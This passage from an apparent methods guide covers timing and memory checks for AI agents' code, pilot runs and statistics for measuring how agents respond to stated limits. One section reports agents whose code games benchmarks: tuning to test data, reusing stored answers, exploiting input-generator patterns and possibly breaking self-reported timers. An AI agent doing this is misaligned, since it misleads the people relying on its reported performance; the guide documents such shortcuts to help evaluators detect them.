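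Fixed memory use also means that a small cut to the limit can greatly reduce the memory left for the agent's code. Of the join's 300 MB limit, the interpreter and tables take 180 MB, which leaves 120 MB for the join. Lowering the limit by 20%, to 240 MB, halves the memory left for the join, and no join could meet a limit below 180 MB. An experimenter who wants to see how the agent responds to tighter limits should therefore choose them by how much memory they leave for the join. Similarly, a measurement error of 2% of the 300 MB total is 6 MB, or 5% of the memory the join can use.

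### Killing the program or judging it later

A checker can set a hard memory cap, so that the system kills any program that needs more, or let the program finish and compare its recorded peak memory use with the limit.

A hard cap reproduces what would happen in a container of that size, and it can keep an adaptive heap small. But killing the program for exceeding the cap doesn't show whether it needed 301 MB or 3 GB. It also cuts the run short, so the check can't determine whether the answer would have been correct or how long the program would have taken.

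A program can also reach its memory cap and still finish successfully. In *SkillEffect*, Wang and Shi (2026) describe a system that rewrites agents' data-processing programs to use less memory. They tested programs under caps from 64 to 2,048 MiB, counting each program's interpreter, libraries, results and file cache toward its cap. In 195 of 750 successful runs, the program reached its cap and the system freed enough memory for it to continue. A checker that treated reaching the cap as a violation would have failed those runs.

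The checker could combine the two methods by running the join under a 600 MB cap, which protects the machine, and recording its peak memory. A join that stays under 300 MB meets the limit. One that peaks between 300 and 600 MB gets another run with a hard cap of 300 MB, which shows whether file cache or an adaptive heap explains the excess. The checker should also time the join under the 300 MB cap, because a program that is fast with plenty of memory may stay under the cap only by spending so much time collecting garbage that it misses its time limit.

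Beyer and colleagues add several precautions:

- Always set some cap, because otherwise the memory available to the program depends on whatever else is running.
- Turn off swapping, which moves pages to disk when memory runs short, or set the same limit on RAM alone and on RAM plus swap. A program could otherwise exceed its limit and continue on disk, only more slowly.
- Use a new control group for each run, since cached pages can stay charged to the old one after the program has ended.
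- If a program breaks the limit, stop all its processes, so that none is left to disturb the next run.

Linux control groups also offer a soft limit, which slows processes down instead of killing them. *TenonAgent* (2026), a paper on running many agents in limited memory, describes how, when this limit is too low, say 400 MB, any operation that needs more memory hits it repeatedly and the agent's work practically stalls. In a check of the join, a soft limit would therefore cause a memory violation to be reported as a time violation.

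### The agent's workspace

An agent needs memory for its own work, such as installing packages and running tests. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) showed that how strictly the experimenter limits this memory can affect the results. Anthropic was running Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and noticed that its scores didn't match the official leaderboard. Up to 6% of tasks were failing because of container errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability.

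Each task comes with recommended resources. Anthropic's set-up guaranteed each container that amount and killed it as soon as it went over, so even a momentary peak was fatal. The leaderboard's provider lets containers exceed their allowance for a while. To measure the effect, Anthropic ran the benchmark under six resource settings, from strict enforcement to no cap, with the same Claude model, tools and tasks. These are the results for three of them:

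| Setting | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Strict enforcement | 5.8% | |
| Three times the allowance | 2.1% | No significant difference (p = 0.40) |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher (p < 0.01) |

Up to three times the allowance, the extra resources mostly prevented crashes in runs that would have failed anyway. Beyond that, infrastructure errors fell by another 1.6 points but success rose by almost 4, so fewer crashes can't explain the whole gain. With more resources, the agent could also use methods that the tighter limits had ruled out. In one task, fitting a Bayesian network, some models begin by installing several large data-science packages. Under a tight cap, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the agent has written any of its solution. Other models write the mathematics themselves with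 the standard library and need far less memory.

If almost 4 of the 6 points came above three times the allowance, about 2 came below it, and a non-significant result doesn't prove that those 2 were due to chance. The recommended resources also include processor capacity, so memory may not account for the full 6 points. A second experiment varied only memory, with ten attempts at each of 227 SWE-bench problems, which are repairs to real code. The success rate was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory.

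Anthropic recommends that benchmarks state a guaranteed amount of memory and a higher level at which the container is killed. The two should be close enough that scores at either level agree within the noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, setting the higher level at three times the guaranteed amount worked. This advice applies to the agent's workspace, not to the code it produces. If the checker let the finished join use three times its 300 MB limit, the limit would mean very little.

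The workspace and the finished program need separate limits because their memory needs are largely unrelated. *AgentCgroup* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) recorded memory use during 144 runs of a coding agent on software tasks. The agent's own framework used about 185 MB throughout. Running tests or installing packages raised the total to between 500 MB and 2 GB, often for only a second or two. In the most extreme run, the peak was 4,060 MB, 15.4 times the average of 264 MB. The true peaks may be higher, because the researchers took only one reading per second and saw changes of up to 2.9 GB between readings.

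If an experimenter capped the workspace at 300 MB to match the join's limit, the framework would leave 115 MB for everything else, and the agent could fail before it produced a join to submit. Repeating a test can make this worse. In most runs the agent ran the same test command at least three times in a row, and these repeats left up to 502 MB unreleased.

The agent's workspace should therefore have ample memory, and the same amount in every prompt version. If the workspace's memory shrank along with the stated limit, the agent might write code that uses less memory because its packages wouldn't install, and the experimenter would mistake that for a response to the prompt. The agent also needs a fair way to test its program, such as a command that runs the join alone in a new control group, under the judging conditions, and prints the peak memory use.

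### Programs written to a memory limit

Correct programs for the same task can need very different amounts of memory. *Correctness isn't Efficiency* (Rajput, Song and colleagues, 2026) gives two ways to find the largest number in every stretch of k neighbouring numbers in a list. One builds all the stretches first. With a million numbers and k = 100, that means 100 million references of 8 bytes each, or about 800 MB. The other goes through the list once and stores at most 100 positions, so it uses almost no memory apart from the list of results, which both need.

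Rajput and colleagues tested 11 models, all well behind current ones, and compared the memory profiles of correct solutions to the same problem. They recorded each solution's memory with tracemalloc, replaced each reading with the highest so far, and scaled the curve so that its peak was 1. They then stretched the curves in time to line them up and averaged the remaining gap between them, which can range from 0 to 1.

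They conclude that correct solutions diverge substantially. Some pairs clearly do, but the models' average scores were all below 0.014, so most pairs had curves of nearly the same shape. The scaling also removes peak memory use, which is what a limit restricts, so a program that peaks at 10 MB and one that peaks at 1 GB can have identical curves. The score also depends on how the tool takes its readings, and rose by about half when the tool read memory every 0.1 ms instead of after every line of code.

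Wang and Shi's data is more useful here because it includes actual memory limits. They used 24 data-processing tasks from six families, such as summarising a spreadsheet or counting the letters in DNA sequences. For each task, they compared a program that loads all the data at once with one that reads it piece by piece or loads only what it needs. On the largest inputs, the programs that loaded everything needed 3.75 to 24 times as much memory to produce the same answer.

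| Cap | Tasks completed when loading everything | Tasks completed with the leaner method |
|---|---|---|
| 64 MiB | 0 | 12 |
| 128 MiB | 0 | 24 |
| 256 MiB | 4 | 24 |
| 512 MiB | 20 | 24 |
| 1,024 MiB | 20 | 24 |
| 2,048 MiB | 24 | 24 |

A cap of 128 or 256 MiB therefore separates the two methods well, while a cap of 2,048 MiB doesn't separate them. In another task, the program had to pick the 64 riskiest events from a log of 750,000. A program that sorted the whole log used 772 MiB, and the system killed it in all three runs with a 128 MiB cap. A program that kept only the 64 riskiest events seen so far used 16 MiB.

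Wang and Shi also gave a model the exact memory cap and the input size and asked it to write the program. After a failure, they gave it its earlier code, the peak memory and whether the answer was correct, and allowed up to two more attempts. It succeeded on 5 of the 24 tasks, 2 of them on the first attempt. The model was Qwen2.5-14B, a small model from 2024, so the low score is weak evidence about current agents.

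The same model had also written programs for these tasks from prompts that didn't mention a cap. It produced a correct program for 10 of the 24 tasks, and 5 of those programs fit under the caps. The count was also 5 when the prompt stated the cap, but the two tests differed in their instructions and feedback, so we can't tell from them whether the model ignored the cap. Also, many of its failures were wrong answers, which would have failed with any amount of memory.

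## Pilot runs to test the checker and divide the effort

The error rates calculated so far assume, for example, 25 ms of noise, no bias and a memory tool that catches short peaks. A pilot tests these assumptions on programs whose correct verdicts are known, before the checker judges any of the agent's programs. It also measures how much the agent's programs differ from one another, which determines how many the experiment needs.

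For the table join, the pilot could go as follows:

1. Prepare reference programs well under, just under, just over and well over the limit.
2. Put each one through the complete check many times and count the wrong verdicts.
3. Repeat this on another day and on another machine.
4. Compare identical conditions in A/A runs.
5. Submit programs that crash or give wrong answers, and interrupt a few checks on purpose.
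6. Have the agent write some programs for one prompt version, and time each of them several times.
7. Fix the rules and the numbers of tasks, programs and timings, then start the real experiment with new programs.

### Programs with known verdicts

The easiest way to get reference programs is to slow one join down by known amounts. Suppose the checker has timed a join a few hundred times under the agreed conditions and found a median of 400 ms. Adding delays of 80, 90, 110, 120 and 200 ms gives joins at 480, 490, 510, 520 and 600 ms. The base time may be off by a millisecond or two, but the differences between the programs are exact. If a 90 ms delay raises the measured time by only 60 ms, the checker is not timing the whole call.

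A delay can be a sleep, a loop that runs until a set time has passed, or a fixed amount of arithmetic. A sleep shows whether the checker measures elapsed or processor time. The timed loop lasts equally long on every machine. Fixed arithmetic takes longer on a slow machine, as real code does, so it is better for detecting one.

Putting the delay in different places tests whether the clock starts and stops where it should. The full statement of the join's limit excludes importing the module and the first three calls, so a 5-second delay in either place should not change the measured time.

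Memory checks can be tested the same way. If a join peaks at 270 MB, allocating an extra 20 MB should keep it under the 300 MB limit, and allocating 40 MB should push it over. The join has to write to the extra block for it to take up physical memory. Holding the 40 MB for only 10 ms shows whether the tool misses short peaks, and allocating it in a child process shows whether the tool includes memory used by child processes. For a latency limit, a deliberate 5-second freeze tests the client. If the client in the earlier example reports one slow request instead of 49, it is waiting for replies before it sends more.

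Joins slowed by a clock-based delay give steadier timings than real joins that take the same time, because the delay adds no noise. Fast code can also be noisier than slow code. In one *Accelerate Bench* task, repeated timings of the original program typically varied by 3.5%, but those of one agent's optimised version varied by 34%. The reference set should therefore include a few real joins written by agents.

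### What the wrong verdicts reveal

Suppose the checker compares the mean of five runs with a cut-off of 500 ms. The table shows how often it should give each reference program the wrong verdict if everything works as planned, and how two common faults change that rate.

| True value | As planned | Machine 2% slow | Noise of 40 ms instead of 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 ms | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |
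| 480 ms | 3.7% | 18% | 13% |
| 490 ms | 19% | 49% | 29% |
| 510 ms | 19% | 3.5% | 29% |
| 520 ms | 3.7% | 0.3% | 13% |
| 600 ms | Almost never | Almost never | Almost never |

A slow machine causes more false violations and fewer false passes, while extra noise causes more of both. Wrong verdicts at 400 or 600 ms suggest a basic error in the checker, such as timing the wrong file, using the wrong units or reading an old result. If the 400 ms join fails only occasionally, the cause is more likely to be a rare disturbance, such as a backup job.

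Sixty checks per program is a reasonable number. If all 60 are correct, we can be 95% confident that the checker's error rate on that program is below 5%. With only 20 checks, all correct, we could say with the same confidence only that it is below 14%. Checking six programs 60 times each, with five runs per check, takes 1,800 runs, or two and a half hours at 5 seconds per run including the restart.

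Sixty verdicts are too few to distinguish an error rate of 19% from one of 29% with much confidence, so the checker should also look at the timings. The 300 timings of each program give its mean to within about 3 ms, and a 2% bias would shift that mean by 10 ms. Counting the verdicts is still worthwhile because it also tests the code that applies the cut-off and records the result.

These are the risks at particular distances from the limit. The overall rates f and g are averages over the agent's programs, so they depend on how close those programs are to the limit. Suppose 80 joins meet the limit. If 60 of them take 400 ms, 10 take 480 ms and 10 take 490 ms, f is 2.8%. If the joins run closer to the limit, with 20 taking 400 ms, 20 taking 480 ms and 40 taking 490 ms, f is 10%. Because f can change like this even when the checker stays the same, any later correction of the results with f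 and g needs separate values for each prompt version.

### Other days, other machines and A/A runs

Spreading the 300 timings of a reference program over at least three sessions shows whether the bias changes between sessions. If all the timings came from one session, they could reflect unusually good conditions. With 100 runs per session, each session's mean has a standard error of 2.5 ms. If the 490 ms join averages 491, 489 and 501 ms, the third mean is more than four standard errors above 490 ms, so something was different in that session.

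Running the pilot on a second machine can reveal missing libraries and unsupported instructions as well as differences in speed. Chen and colleagues ran three rounds on each of four machine types, which is a good design for a pilot if the limit is meant to hold on every type tested.

Programs can keep their ranking on a new machine while their speeds change a lot. In *HPCAgent-Bench*, Budanaz, Paleari and colleagues (2026) had agents speed up kernels (small, compute-heavy routines), then timed the results on a second machine with a different processor. Of the answers in C, 29% used instructions specific to the first processor and couldn't be tested there. Among the rest, the ranking of the speed-ups was almost the same on both machines (a rank correlation of 0.96, where 1 is perfect agreement), but the average speed-up over the baseline was 1.61 times as large on the second machine. A shift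 like that could change many verdicts against a fixed limit.

An A/A run compares two identical conditions, most simply a program with itself. *Accelerate Bench* did this for the original programs of its 32 tasks, where the ratio should be exactly 1. The median was 0.999, but the ratios ranged from 0.923 to 1.017. A single comparison can therefore be off by almost 8% even when the median is close to correct.

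For an experiment on stated limits, the checker could take 40 joins and time each one under two labels, "none" and "limit-250ms", in random order. Any difference between the labels is an error, caused for instance by the length of a directory name. With three timings of each join under each label and 5% noise, the average difference has a standard error of 0.65%. An average difference of more than about 1.3% would suggest that the label affects the timings.

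A second kind of A/A run includes the agent. The experimenter gives the agent the same prompt version under two labels and compares the resulting programs. If 70% of programs meet the limit and each group has 40 programs, the two compliance rates will differ by more than 20 percentage points about one time in twenty. Randomly splitting one group of 80 programs would show the same chance variation, but it couldn't detect faults linked to the label, because all 80 would have the same label.

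Stored timings can be used for one more test without new runs. *Accelerate Bench* increased every baseline time in an earlier set of results by 1% and recalculated the scores. Of 625 correct programs, 50 that had scored zero now received a positive score, although only six were within 1% of the benchmark's target speed-up of 1.25. In a limit check, the experimenter can multiply all timings by 0.99 and, separately, by 1.01, and count the verdicts that change. If many do, better calibration will help more than extra runs.

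### Crashes, wrong answers and harness faults

The harness is the software that runs the agent and the checks. When it fails, or when a program crashes or gives a wrong answer, the result shouldn't count as a violation of the time limit. The experimenter should decide how to record each case before the experiment starts.

| What happened | Record as | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong or incomplete answer | Incorrect | Give no time or memory verdict |
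| Crash inside the program | Crashed | Rerun on the same input to see whether it recurs |
| Still running at ten times the time limit | Breaks the time limit, correctness unknown | Stop all its processes |
| Killed at a cap well above the memory limit | Breaks the memory limit, no time verdict | Save the logs |
| Power cut, full disk or error in the checker | Harness fault | Repeat the whole check |
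| Agent's session failed for outside reasons | No program | Use a replacement run chosen in advance |

Many benchmarks combine several of these outcomes. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, submitted model-written solutions to LeetCode and gave zero to everything the judge didn't accept. Of these runs, 7.3% exceeded the time limit and 0.9% the memory limit, but they scored the same as wrong answers. Such a score is fine for measuring how often a model solves a problem, but you can't calculate a compliance rate from it.

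Counting incorrect joins and slow joins together can also hide how the agent responds to a stated limit. Suppose the agent writes 50 joins with no stated time limit and 50 with a limit of 250 ms, and the checker tests whether each join takes less than 500 ms. Without a stated limit, 2 joins are incorrect and 36 of the other 48 pass the test. With the stated limit, the agent takes more risks, so 10 joins are incorrect and 36 of the other 40 pass. If incorrect joins count as violations, both groups have a compliance rate of 72%. Among correct joins, the rate is 75% without the stated limit and 90% with it.

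Leaving out the incorrect joins can also bias the results, because the agent's fastest attempts may be the incorrect ones. The report should therefore give, for each prompt version, the shares of joins that were correct and within the limit, correct but over it, and incorrect.

Some failures don't recur when the same program is checked again. *Accelerate Bench* judged 173 finished programs twice more, and ten were correct in only one of the two judgments. For seven of the ten, the numerical error exceeded the tolerance in the other judgment, and the remaining three failed to run. Either the program or the machine may cause an intermittent crash, so the checker needs evidence from outside the program, such as a system log, before it classifies the crash as a harness fault.

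Harness faults can be very common. For eight agents in an earlier version of *Accelerate Bench*, 768 runs received a score, while 349 got none because of failed model connections, cancelled jobs, verifier faults and similar problems. In the current version, a replacement run's result counts whatever it is, so nobody can keep replacing runs until a good one appears. Long sessions are more likely to be interrupted, so if a tight limit makes the agent work longer, replacing interrupted runs will remove some of its most thorough attempts. The experimenter should therefore count the replacements for each prompt version.

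Some runs are hard to classify. In *Accelerate Bench*, the provider's safety system stopped three of Claude Opus 5.5's 32 runs. The benchmark reports the agent's score both ways, as 59.4% with those runs counted as failures and 65.6% with them left out.

### Keeping the judge separate from the agent

The agent's code should not report its own running time. It might start its timer late by mistake, and any code that shares a process with the timer can affect the timer. Even without intending to deceive, an agent that tries many changes and keeps whatever lowers the reported time will keep a change that breaks the timer as readily as one that speeds up the join.

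A separate process should therefore start the clock, tell the join's process to begin, and stop the clock when that process signals that the join has finished. These two messages take far less than a millisecond. Sending the tables would take much longer, so the join's process should load them before the clock starts.

Budanaz and colleagues use an external judge of this kind. The agent can submit a program for practice and learn its speed-up, but the judge chooses the inputs, checks the answers and measures the time. It generates the practice inputs from one secret random seed and the final grading inputs from another. The inputs also change between repeated timings, so a program gains nothing by storing its last answer. In a test with fixed inputs, one program that reused stored results appeared to be 5,309 times as fast as the baseline, but it was only 20 times as fast on new inputs.

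Cui, Ma and colleagues (2026) show in *PERFOPT-Bench* that correct output isn't enough to establish that a program is faster in general. They gave seven combinations of model and agent software 12 optimisation tasks and audited a few speed-ups that were far larger than expected. Some of these programs were fitted to the benchmark's own tests. They list seven such results, with measured speed-ups of up to 493×. When they repeated the evaluation with stricter instructions, six of the results fell between 1.0× and 13.1×, and they discarded the seventh. A single expert reviewed the suspicious cases, so the audit can't show how common shortcuts are.

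It isn't always clear whether a program is tuned to its user's real data, which is good engineering, or to the test data, which makes it useless to that user. Cui and colleagues suggest asking whether the gain would remain if the test data were replaced with equivalent data. The checker can test this directly by timing each join on a second set of hidden tables that fit the same description.

Shortcuts are harder to notice in a limit check than in a speed-up benchmark. A 493-fold speed-up looks suspicious, but a join that takes 450 ms when the limit is 500 ms does not, even if it would take 900 ms on other data. Auditing only the extreme results can therefore miss shortcuts.

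The agent can still be told the test conditions, because only the seed and the code that generates the tables stay hidden. Budanaz and colleagues let agents read the input generator for one task, and 12 final answers relied on a pattern in the generated data that the task didn't guarantee. These programs were correct on every input from that generator but wrong on other valid inputs. If the join's generator sorted the keys, an agent that read it could likewise skip the sorting step.

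The agent's practice tool should use the same rule as the final check. In the *HPCAgent-Bench* experiments, the tool reported the fastest of five runs. This does little harm when the goal is just the fastest code, but with a 500 ms limit, a 520 ms join would often appear to comply. Every prompt version also needs the same access to the tool, because feedback affects the result. Agents with one submission and no way to measure their programs produced code about 12% slower than agents with unlimited practice and submissions.

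### How much programs for the same prompt differ

An agent may write very different programs when it gets the same prompt twice. In *Dynamic Stability of LLM-Generated Code*, Rajput, Bonkoungou and colleagues (2025) give the example of removing duplicate customer records, where one correct program uses a hash set and another compares the records with each other. They compared correct programs by the mix of basic interpreter instructions each contains and executes, and found substantial differences between programs for the same problem. Because this measure ignores the total number of instructions, a loop that runs a thousand times longer may look nearly the same, so a study of time limits has to measure running times directly.

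Budanaz and colleagues ran an A/A study, published in October 2026. They gave two models the same four kernels 20 times each, at two settings of temperature, which controls how randomly a model chooses its words. They calculated the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the speed-up. On this scale, a standard deviation of 0.05 means a typical variation of about 5%, and one of 0.69 means a factor of two.

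At the default temperature, this standard deviation ranged from near 0 to 1.7. The largest value came from Qwen3.8-27B on a text-search kernel. Its 20 programs used four different algorithms, some of them spread over several processor cores, and their speed-ups ranged from 0.51 to almost 100. At the other extreme, all 20 of OSS-120B's programs for another kernel ran at 0.99 times the baseline speed. Setting the temperature to zero reduced the variation among Qwen's text-search programs but doubled it among OSS-120B's.

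The variation limits what an experiment can detect. For a paired comparison of two conditions with one program per kernel in each, Budanaz and colleagues give the formula

smallest detectable ratio = exp(2.8 × √2 × σ/√n),

where σ is the standard deviation of the log speed-up between runs and n the number of kernels. The factor 2.8 gives an 80% chance of finding a real effect at the 5% significance level. With 40 kernels, the ratio is about 1.3 for OSS-120B (σ = 0.41) and 2.0 for Qwen3.8-27B (σ = 1.09). One run per kernel could therefore easily miss a stated limit that makes code 20% faster. These values of σ come from only four kernels, and the text-search kernel has a large influence on both, so another set of tasks could give quite different results.

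The pilot has to time finished programs again to separate timing noise from differences between programs. *Accelerate Bench* did this with the 96 programs from three full runs of GPT-6 Astra. The agent's overall score had a standard deviation of 2.5 points between the three runs, and 1.5 points when the judge measured the same programs again. Measurement therefore accounts for about a third of the variance (1.5²/2.5²), and the agent for the rest. This split is very rough because it comes from three runs, and the 95% interval for the measurement share runs from 7% to over 100%.

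The agent's pilot programs also show whether the limit is useful. If they all meet it or all fail, the experimenter should change the limit or the inputs. Cui and colleagues adjusted their tasks until a pilot agent solved about 45% of them. The final results should exclude programs used to set the limit, because the limit was chosen to suit them.

### Comparing two prompt versions in pairs

Budanaz and colleagues propose a protocol for testing any single change to an agent's setup, so it can be used to test a change to the stated limit. Both setups get the same tasks, the same budgets and hidden final inputs. For each task that both setups solve, the experimenter takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two speeds. Comparing each task only with itself removes the effect of differences in difficulty between tasks.

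A sign-flip test then checks whether the average could be due to chance. If the change has no effect, each log ratio is as likely to be positive as negative. The test flips the signs in every possible combination, or in 19,999 random ones if there are more than 16 tasks, and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed one.

In the paper's example, both setups solve seven tasks. The change doubles the speed on three of them, halves it on one and leaves the other three unchanged. The geometric mean speed rises by a factor of 1.22, but 10 of the 16 ways to assign a doubling or halving to the four changed tasks give an average change at least as large in either direction. The p-value is 0.63, so the apparent 22% gain is no evidence of an effect.

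The protocol also tests for equivalence. Two speeds count as equivalent if the whole 90% confidence interval for their ratio lies within a factor of 1.2 of no change. A comparison that establishes neither a difference nor equivalence is inconclusive. Of the 48 comparisons in *HPCAgent-Bench*, 6 showed a difference in speed, 5 showed equivalence and 37 were inconclusive. An experiment on stated limits also needs to separate equivalence from inconclusive results, because failing to detect a response to a limit doesn't show that the agent ignores it.

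### Dividing the budget between programs and timings

Suppose an experimenter compares two prompt versions on the join, with 40 programs for each. The logarithm of the running time has a standard deviation of 0.50 between programs and 0.05 between timings of one program. With n programs per version and k timings per program, the difference between the two average log times has the standard error

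√(2 × (0.50² + 0.05²/k)/n).

| Programs per version | Timings per program | Total timings | Standard error | Smallest detectable ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1 | 80 | 0.1124 | 1.37 |
| 40 | 3 | 240 | 0.1120 | 1.37 |
| 40 | 30 | 2,400 | 0.1118 | 1.37 |
| 80 | 1 | 160 | 0.0795 | 1.25 |
| 160 | 1 | 320 | 0.0562 | 1.17 |

With 40 programs per version, going from 1 timing per program to 30 barely changes the standard error, and no number of timings can bring it below 0.1118. Doubling the number of programs cuts it to about 0.080, and detecting a 10% difference would take about 436 programs per version. Adding programs may take far longer than adding timings, though, since a timing takes seconds and *Accelerate Bench* gives an agent up to eight hours per program.

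Thirty timings per program make more sense for comparing existing programs, because variation between newly written programs doesn't affect the comparison. Le and colleagues used 30 to compare pairs of existing programs. Where they found significant differences, the average gains were between 6.6% and 27.1%, depending on the benchmark.

Individual verdicts may still need more timings, but only for programs near the limit. If half the programs take longer than 500 ms, about 13 of the 80 will have a first reading within 10% of the limit. Timing each of those 13 programs 20 more times adds 260 runs, compared with 2,320 for timing all 80 programs 29 more times. The new timings keep the risk of a wrong verdict below 5% for programs at least 2% from the limit.

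### Adding more tasks

An experimenter who wants a result that holds beyond the join also has to choose the number of tasks. Zhou and colleagues studied a similar choice with 16 models, 99 problems and two prompts, running each combination five times. They split the variance of a model's score into two parts:

variance of the score = (V + W/R)/N,

where V is the variance in the success rate between problems, W the average variance between runs on one problem, R the number of runs per problem and N the number of problems. Even unlimited runs can't remove V/N, so repetition can reduce the variance by a factor of at most 1 + W/V.

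The median of this factor was 1.34, so unlimited repetition would narrow a typical confidence interval by only 14%, and by 23% for the model that gained most. On average, a model got the same result in all five runs on about 80% of the problems, which left little variation for repetition to average out. The models ran at a low temperature, and a higher one would probably make repetition more useful.

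These percentages don't apply directly to a comparison of prompt versions, because pairing removes the differences in difficulty between tasks, but the response to the limit may still vary between tasks. For example, its standard deviation might be 0.10 on the log scale, with a budget that again allows 40 programs per version, each timed once. Writing all the programs for one task would then give a standard error of 0.150 for the average response across tasks. Spreading them over ten tasks, with four programs per version for each task, would reduce it to 0.117.

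New tasks also cost money, because someone has to write them, choose inputs and set limits. Zhou and colleagues balance the two costs with a formula that, for this comparison, becomes

programs per version and task = √((0.50² + 0.05²)/0.10² × cost of a task/cost of an agent run).

If a task costs as much as ten agent runs, the best number is about 16 runs per task, though anything from 8 to 30 gives an interval less than 5% wider for the same money. At the same cost ratio, Zhou and colleagues' figures give only about two runs per problem, because their results varied much more between problems than between repeated runs.

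Zhou and colleagues recommend two or three runs per problem in a pilot, mainly because one run per problem can't separate the two kinds of variance. For a limit check, the equivalent is at least two programs per task and at least two timings per program, with each timing in a new process.

All these budgets assume that the agent's runs are independent, that both prompt versions have the same spread, and that the average log time is a sensible summary. If half the joins take 300 ms and the other half take 30 seconds, the average describes neither group, and reporting how often the agent chose each method is better. The budgets also don't account for bias.

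The most important assumption is that programs differ from each other much more than repeated timings of one program do. If the standard deviation between programs were 0.05 instead of 0.50, going from 1 timing per program to 30 would lower the standard error from 0.0158 to 0.0114, about as much as doubling the number of programs. OSS-120B's 20 nearly identical results for one kernel show that programs can differ very little, so the experimenter should measure both spreads in the pilot before adding programs or timings.

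## Estimating how strongly the agent responds to the limit

Once the checker has measured the programs from all four prompt versions, an obvious summary is the share in each version that met the limit in its own prompt. But as with the agent that always writes the same 450 ms join, this share falls when the limit tightens even if the agent ignores it, and the fall can be large. Suppose an agent that ignores limits writes joins whose true times are lognormal, which means that the logarithms of the times form a bell curve. If the median is 400 ms and the logarithms have a standard deviation of 0.5, the share of joins under a limit L is

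Φ(ln(L/400)/0.5).

This gives compliance rates of 97% at a limit of 1,000 ms, 67% at 500 ms and 17% at 250 ms. Compliance falls by 80 percentage points even though the agent does not respond to the limit.

Compliance can also fall when an agent responds strongly. Suppose a second agent writes the same joins under the 1,000 ms limit, but makes them 20% faster under the 500 ms limit and 40% faster under the 250 ms limit. Its compliance is 97%, 81% and 53%. The agent wrote much faster code under the tighter limits, but someone who saw only these three figures might conclude that it handles tight limits badly.

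### Judging every program against the same limits

Judging every program against every limit, whichever limit its prompt stated, solves this problem and requires no new measurements. The results for the second agent are as follows.

| Prompt version | Median time | Under 1,000 ms | Under 500 ms | Under 250 ms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No time limit | 400 ms | 97% | 67% | 17% |
| 1,000 ms | 400 ms | 97% | 67% | 17% |
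| 500 ms | 320 ms | 99% | 81% | 31% |
| 250 ms | 240 ms | 99.8% | 93% | 53% |

The share of joins under 250 ms rises from 17% to 53% down the last column, which reflects a real change in the code. If the agent ignored limits, all four rows would be the same.

The size of the difference depends on the limit used for judging. Between the first and third rows it is 14 points at 500 ms but only 2 points at 1,000 ms, where nearly all the joins pass anyway. The ratio of the medians, 320/400 = 0.8, doesn't depend on a limit. To compare responses to different changes in the limit, the experimenter can calculate

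sensitivity = ln(ratio of median times)/ln(ratio of stated limits).

A sensitivity of 0 means the agent doesn't respond to the limit, and 1 means its times fall in proportion to the limit. Halving the limit from 500 to 250 ms lowers the second agent's median from 320 to 240 ms, so its sensitivity is ln 0.75/ln 0.5, or about 0.4.

A single ratio can miss a change in the shape of the distribution. *Quality Assurance of LLM-generated Code* (2025) compared the runtime and memory distributions of code that models were asked to optimise for different qualities. When DeepSeek-Reasoner was asked to optimise for memory, the memory use of its code became more spread out. Plotting a curve for each prompt version, with the share of programs that run under each time, helps show such changes. The vertical gap between two curves is the difference in compliance at a given time limit, and the horizontal gap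 shows how much faster one version's programs are.

### An experiment with two memory limits

*Substrate-Aware AI Agents* (Agrawal, 2026) varied a stated memory limit in this way. Three models wrote programs to add up the distances between all pairs of 8,000 vectors. Each model wrote five programs with no limit, five with a 128 MB limit and five with a 96 MB limit. The table gives the mean peak memory and, in brackets, how many of the five programs were correct and used at most 96 MiB.

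| Model | No limit | 128 MB limit | 96 MB limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 256 MiB (0) | 108 MiB (0) | 88 MiB (4) |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 119 MiB (1) | 65 MiB (5) | 61 MiB (5) |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 452 MiB (0) | 158 MiB (0) | 118 MiB (3) |

All 5 programs Claude wrote under a 128 MB limit met that limit, and 4 of the 5 it wrote under a 96 MB limit met theirs. When both groups were checked against 96 MiB, none of the programs written under the 128 MB limit passed, compared with 4 of the 5 written under the 96 MB limit.

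Applying the sensitivity formula to these means gives about 0.7 for Claude, 0.2 for GPT and 1.0 for Gemini. Gemini's memory use fell in proportion to the limit, yet Gemini broke its limits most often. GPT always complied, and its memory use hardly changed when the limit was lowered, but its programs were already far below both limits and didn't have to use less memory to comply.

With five programs per group, these figures are very uncertain. An exact test gives p = 0.048 for Claude's change from 0 to 4 and p = 0.17 for Gemini's change from 0 to 3. Only the versions with a memory limit also included a 10-second time limit, so comparing 128 MB with 96 MB isolates the effect of the memory limit better than comparing either with no limit.

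Other changes in wording can affect performance. Budanaz and colleagues gave agents the same kernels either as a plain prompt or as a code repository with a reported performance issue. The repository version made Kimi-K2.7's code 22% slower, but the average change across all three models was small enough to be due to chance.

### How wrong verdicts shrink a difference

The shares in a comparison like this come from verdicts, and some verdicts are wrong. Let c be the true compliance rate of one prompt version and p the rate the checker reports. Compliant programs pass with probability 1 − f and violating programs pass with probability g, so on average

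p = c(1 − f) + (1 − c)g = g + c(1 − f − g).

If f and g are the same for two prompt versions, the first g drops out when we subtract one reported rate from the other:

p₂ − p₁ = (1 − f − g)(c₂ − c₁).

Suppose the true rates are 40% without a limit and 70% with one, and that f is 0.2 and g is 0.1. The checker then reports 38% and 59%, a difference of 21 points, which is 0.7 times the true difference of 30 points.

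If the true difference is zero, the right-hand side is zero for any f and g. Constant errors can therefore hide a response to the limit, but on average they can't create one.

Medical trials have the same problem when researchers turn a questionnaire score into "responded" or "did not respond". *Addressing Bias in Responder Analysis of Patient-Reported Outcomes* (Cappelleri and Chambers, 2021) re-examines a drug trial in which 48% of treated patients and 14% of those on placebo counted as responders. Correcting for the known error rates of the cut-off changed these figures to 43% and 2%. The difference between the two rates rose from 34 to about 40 points, while their ratio rose from 3.5 to almost 19. Differences are usually safer to report than ratios, because a small error in a rate near zero can change the ratio greatly.

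### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Solving the equation for p gives the true compliance rate:

c = (p − g)/(1 − f − g).

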